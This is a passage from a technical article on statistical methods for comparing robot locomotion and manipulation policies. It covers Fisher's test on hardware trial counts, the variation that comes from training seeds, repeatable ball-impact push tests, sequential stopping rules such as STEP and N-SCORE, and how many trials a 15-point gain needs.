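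$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{26}{x}\binom{14}{20-x}}{\binom{40}{20}}$$

This is 0.0083 for x = 9 and 0.0010 for x = 8, and smaller values of x add less than 0.0001. The total is 0.0094. Doubling it, to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.019.

| Terrain | Randomized policy | Adversarially trained policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.02 |
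| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.03 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.24 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.24 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.34 |

Only the p-values for stairs and slopes fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even these two results are doubtful when taken alone, because running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.01 here, and no terrain meets that.

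But the differences on all five terrains point the same way, and pooling the trials gives totals of 64 of 100 and 90 of 100. That is a gap of 26 points, with an interval of about 15 to 37 and a p-value below 0.0001. Comparing the policies within each terrain before combining the results gives almost the same answer, so the mix of easy and hard ground doesn't explain the gap. Treating the terrains as five paired data points, as with the Baxter's objects, still gives an interval of 13 to 39 points, so the G1 result is considerably stronger than the grasping result.

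Pooling assumes that the trials are independent, but twenty climbs of the same staircase from the same starting point might share the same lucky or unlucky footfall. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the order of the trials. If they ran one policy all morning and the other all afternoon, warmer motors or looser gravel could account for some of the gap. Such changes can have a large effect. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from one set of starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all 8 attempts from the same positions.

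### The other hardware counts

Fisher's test also helps to sort the remaining comparisons. The cart-pole row assumes 15 trials per controller, which is consistent with the published percentages.

| Comparison | Successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| D'Claw under learned attack (amplitude 0.5), adversarial against ordinary training | 43 and 1 of 50 | below 0.0001 |
| Cart-pole, worst-case disturbances against none | 15 and 11 of 15 | 0.10 |
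| S40 under tugs, gameplay filter against no filter | 7 and 0 of 10 | 0.003 |
| S40 under tugs, gameplay filter against critic filter | 7 and 4 of 10 | 0.37 |
| S40 on uneven terrain, gameplay filter against no filter | 10 and 5 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Go2 under tugs, gameplay filter against manufacturer's controller | 8 and 7 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Go2 touchdowns, safety filter against early termination | 7 and 5 of 10 | 0.65 |

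A high p-value doesn't show that two methods are equally good. With ten runs each, the difference between a method that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time will often not be statistically significant. But the claw's result is far too large to attribute to chance.

### Luck in training

All these tests treat the trained networks as fixed, so they can show that one particular G1 policy walks better than another, but not that adversarial training would produce a better policy next time. That depends on how much policies vary when researchers repeat the same training with new seeds.

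Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even if the two methods were equally good, the difference between one policy of each kind would have a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2) from random variation in training alone. Running a thousand trials per policy wouldn't reduce this variation. Adding the chance variation from 100 trials per policy brings the standard error to about 15 points, and the G1's gap of 26 points would no longer be significant.

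The real variation could be smaller or larger. On Laux and colleagues' arm, the gap of 32 points was 1.7 times its standard error, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 30 points among policies trained in the same way. Part of that spread comes from giving each policy only 12 attempts. With five policies per method, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −11 to 75 points. This is the widest interval, even though the experiment accounted for training luck most fully. The other intervals would also widen if they included training luck, so the width doesn't reflect a flaw in the experiment's design.

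### Making a push repeatable

In tests with pushes, the pushes are another source of variation, because a person can't push two robots equally hard. Using a falling or swinging weight instead removes much of this variation.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, hit a Booster T1 humanoid with a 10-kilogram ball released from a height of 1.3 metres. They estimate that the impulse was up to about 50 newton-seconds, and simple mechanics gives the same figure. If the ball descends 1.3 metres before contact, its speed is

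$$v=\sqrt{2gh}=\sqrt{2\times9.81\times1.3}\approx5.05\ \text{m/s}$$

whether it drops freely or swings on a rope, ignoring friction. Its momentum is 10 × 5.05, or about 50 newton-seconds. If the ball stops dead on contact, all of this passes to the robot. For a 30-kilogram robot, it would mean a sudden change in speed of about 1.7 metres per second if nothing resisted the blow.

The true impulse also depends on how the ball rebounds. For a collision between a ball of mass m and a free body of mass M,

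$$J=(1+e)\,\frac{mM}{m+M}\,v$$

where e is 0 if the two move off together and 1 if they bounce apart without losing energy. With a 30-kilogram body, J is 38 newton-seconds for e = 0, and it reaches 50 when e is one-third, the value at which the ball stops dead. The height needs care as well. If 1.3 metres was the height above the floor and the ball struck the robot's chest at 0.7 metres, it descended only 0.6 metres and carried about 34 newton-seconds.

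Even with these uncertainties, the blow is easy to repeat. A 5-centimetre error in the release height changes the ball's momentum by only about 2%, and the same ball hitting the same padded spot should rebound in much the same way each time. The experimenter can also adjust the strength of the blow precisely. Momentum grows with the square root of the height, so releasing the ball from a quarter of the height halves its momentum. An experimenter could measure each policy's breaking point by raising the ball step by step until the robot falls. The point in the robot's stride at which the ball arrives is the one remaining source of variation, and using a foot sensor to trigger the release would help reduce it.

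*Booster Lab* provides no evidence for adversarial training. Chen and colleagues trained the robot with adversarial motion priors and intermittent pushes, but they did not use a network to choose the pushes. They show snapshots of the robot recovering but do not say how many times the ball hit it, and they did not test a second policy. Their ball test would be more useful if it compared two policies, each taking 20 blows from the same height.

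### What a convincing report would contain

Most of the published advice on testing robot policies concerns arms that fold shirts or clear tables, but it applies just as well to walking robots. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that whoever designs the behaviour should write detailed success criteria before the tests, and that someone else should score them. They also recommend matching the starting conditions, for example by overlaying an earlier camera image, and alternating between policies within one session without telling the evaluator which is running. If the G1 researchers had done this, warmer motors and looser gravel would have affected both policies about equally.

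The report should give counts as well as percentages. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculate an 11% probability that the policy with the lower score was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that probability would be close to zero.

A report should also describe how the robot failed. In a sample report on placing an energy bar on a tray, two policies scored 13 and 14 out of 20, too close to tell which was better. But one mostly failed to grasp the bar, while the other always picked it up and then put it in the wrong place. A similar breakdown would be valuable for the G1. Zhang and colleagues mention that the randomized policy often tripped on thin ridges, and a count of those falls would show how much of the 26-point gap they account for.

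Scoring needs a separate check, as in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, where people who had not run the robots reviewed the scoring sheets. The researchers then tested every pair of policies. Since k policies make k(k − 1)/2 pairs, a hardware test of Long and colleagues' four policies would involve six comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008.

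A convincing report on policies trained against a learned adversary also needs results from several separately trained policies per method, a matched baseline, the force and timing of every push, and video of every trial, including falls.

### When to stop testing

Experimenters often look at the results so far and decide whether to run more trials. With an ordinary significance test, this is a form of p-hacking, because each extra look is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Checking at five evenly spaced points can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

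Snyder and colleagues designed a method called STEP to avoid this. The experimenter chooses a maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm across all possible stopping points. In a towel-folding test with success rates of 56% and 92%, it needed 19 to 23 trials per policy instead of the 50 the team had run.

STEP handles only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial scores between 0 and 1 with a method called N-SCORE. It works like a gambler's bankroll. The bankroll X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it becomes

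$$X_{n+1}=\big(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big)X_n$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new policy and the baseline, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method sets before seeing them. With a stake of 0.5 and scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the bankroll grows by 20%. If the new policy is no better, the chance that the bankroll ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the experimenter can stop there with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Seventeen pairs in a row like this one would be enough.

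Comparing policies usually takes fewer trials with partial scores than with pass-or-fail results. Over five real manipulation tasks, Snyder and colleagues needed 286 trials with partial scores and 376 with pass-or-fail results. One apple-cutting comparison was still undecided after 50 pass-or-fail trials per policy but took 29 with partial scores. A walking test could be scored by the share of the course the robot covered before falling, and the G1's dance by the time it stayed up. Both kinds of scoring still require independent trials, so neither solves the problem of ten tries on the same ring toy.

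### How many trials a 15-point gain needs

For a test with a fixed number of trials, the number needed per policy is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For a 90% chance, 1.28 replaces the 0.84.

| True success rates | Trials per policy, 80% chance | Trials per policy, 90% chance |
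|---|---|---|
| 50% and 65% | 167 | 223 |
| 65% and 80% | 136 | 181 |
| 80% and 95% | 73 | 97 |

Fisher's test is slightly conservative and requires about a dozen more trials in each case. It is therefore reasonable to plan around 150 trials per policy to detect a 15-point gain, well above the number in any of these studies. With 20 trials per policy, an experiment can reliably detect only gains of about 40 points or more.

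Snyder and colleagues compared policies on a physical arm that placed a carrot on a plate. For gaps of 8 and 9 points, 100 trials per policy were not enough to decide which policy was better. They estimate that it would take about 500, which is close to the formula's 490 and 445.

These figures assume independent trials and ignore variation between training runs. For grasping, the number of objects matters more than the number of tries per object. If the benefit varies between objects as much as it did on the Baxter, detecting a 15-point gain would take about 28 objects with ten tries each. If separately trained policies vary by 10 points, a laboratory would need about 15 policies per method with 17 trials each, or about 510 trials across both methods. Few laboratories will run that many on a humanoid. A more practical compromise would be to measure the variation between policies in simulation,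 then test three or four policies per method on the robot.

Larger effects need far fewer trials. If the claw's success rates under learned attack really are 86% and 2%, five attempts per policy would give about an 80% chance of a significant result. Replaying a learned attack through a robot's software is therefore a repeatable test that needs few trials. However, it measures how the robot copes with an opponent, and a buyer may care more about how it handles stairs.
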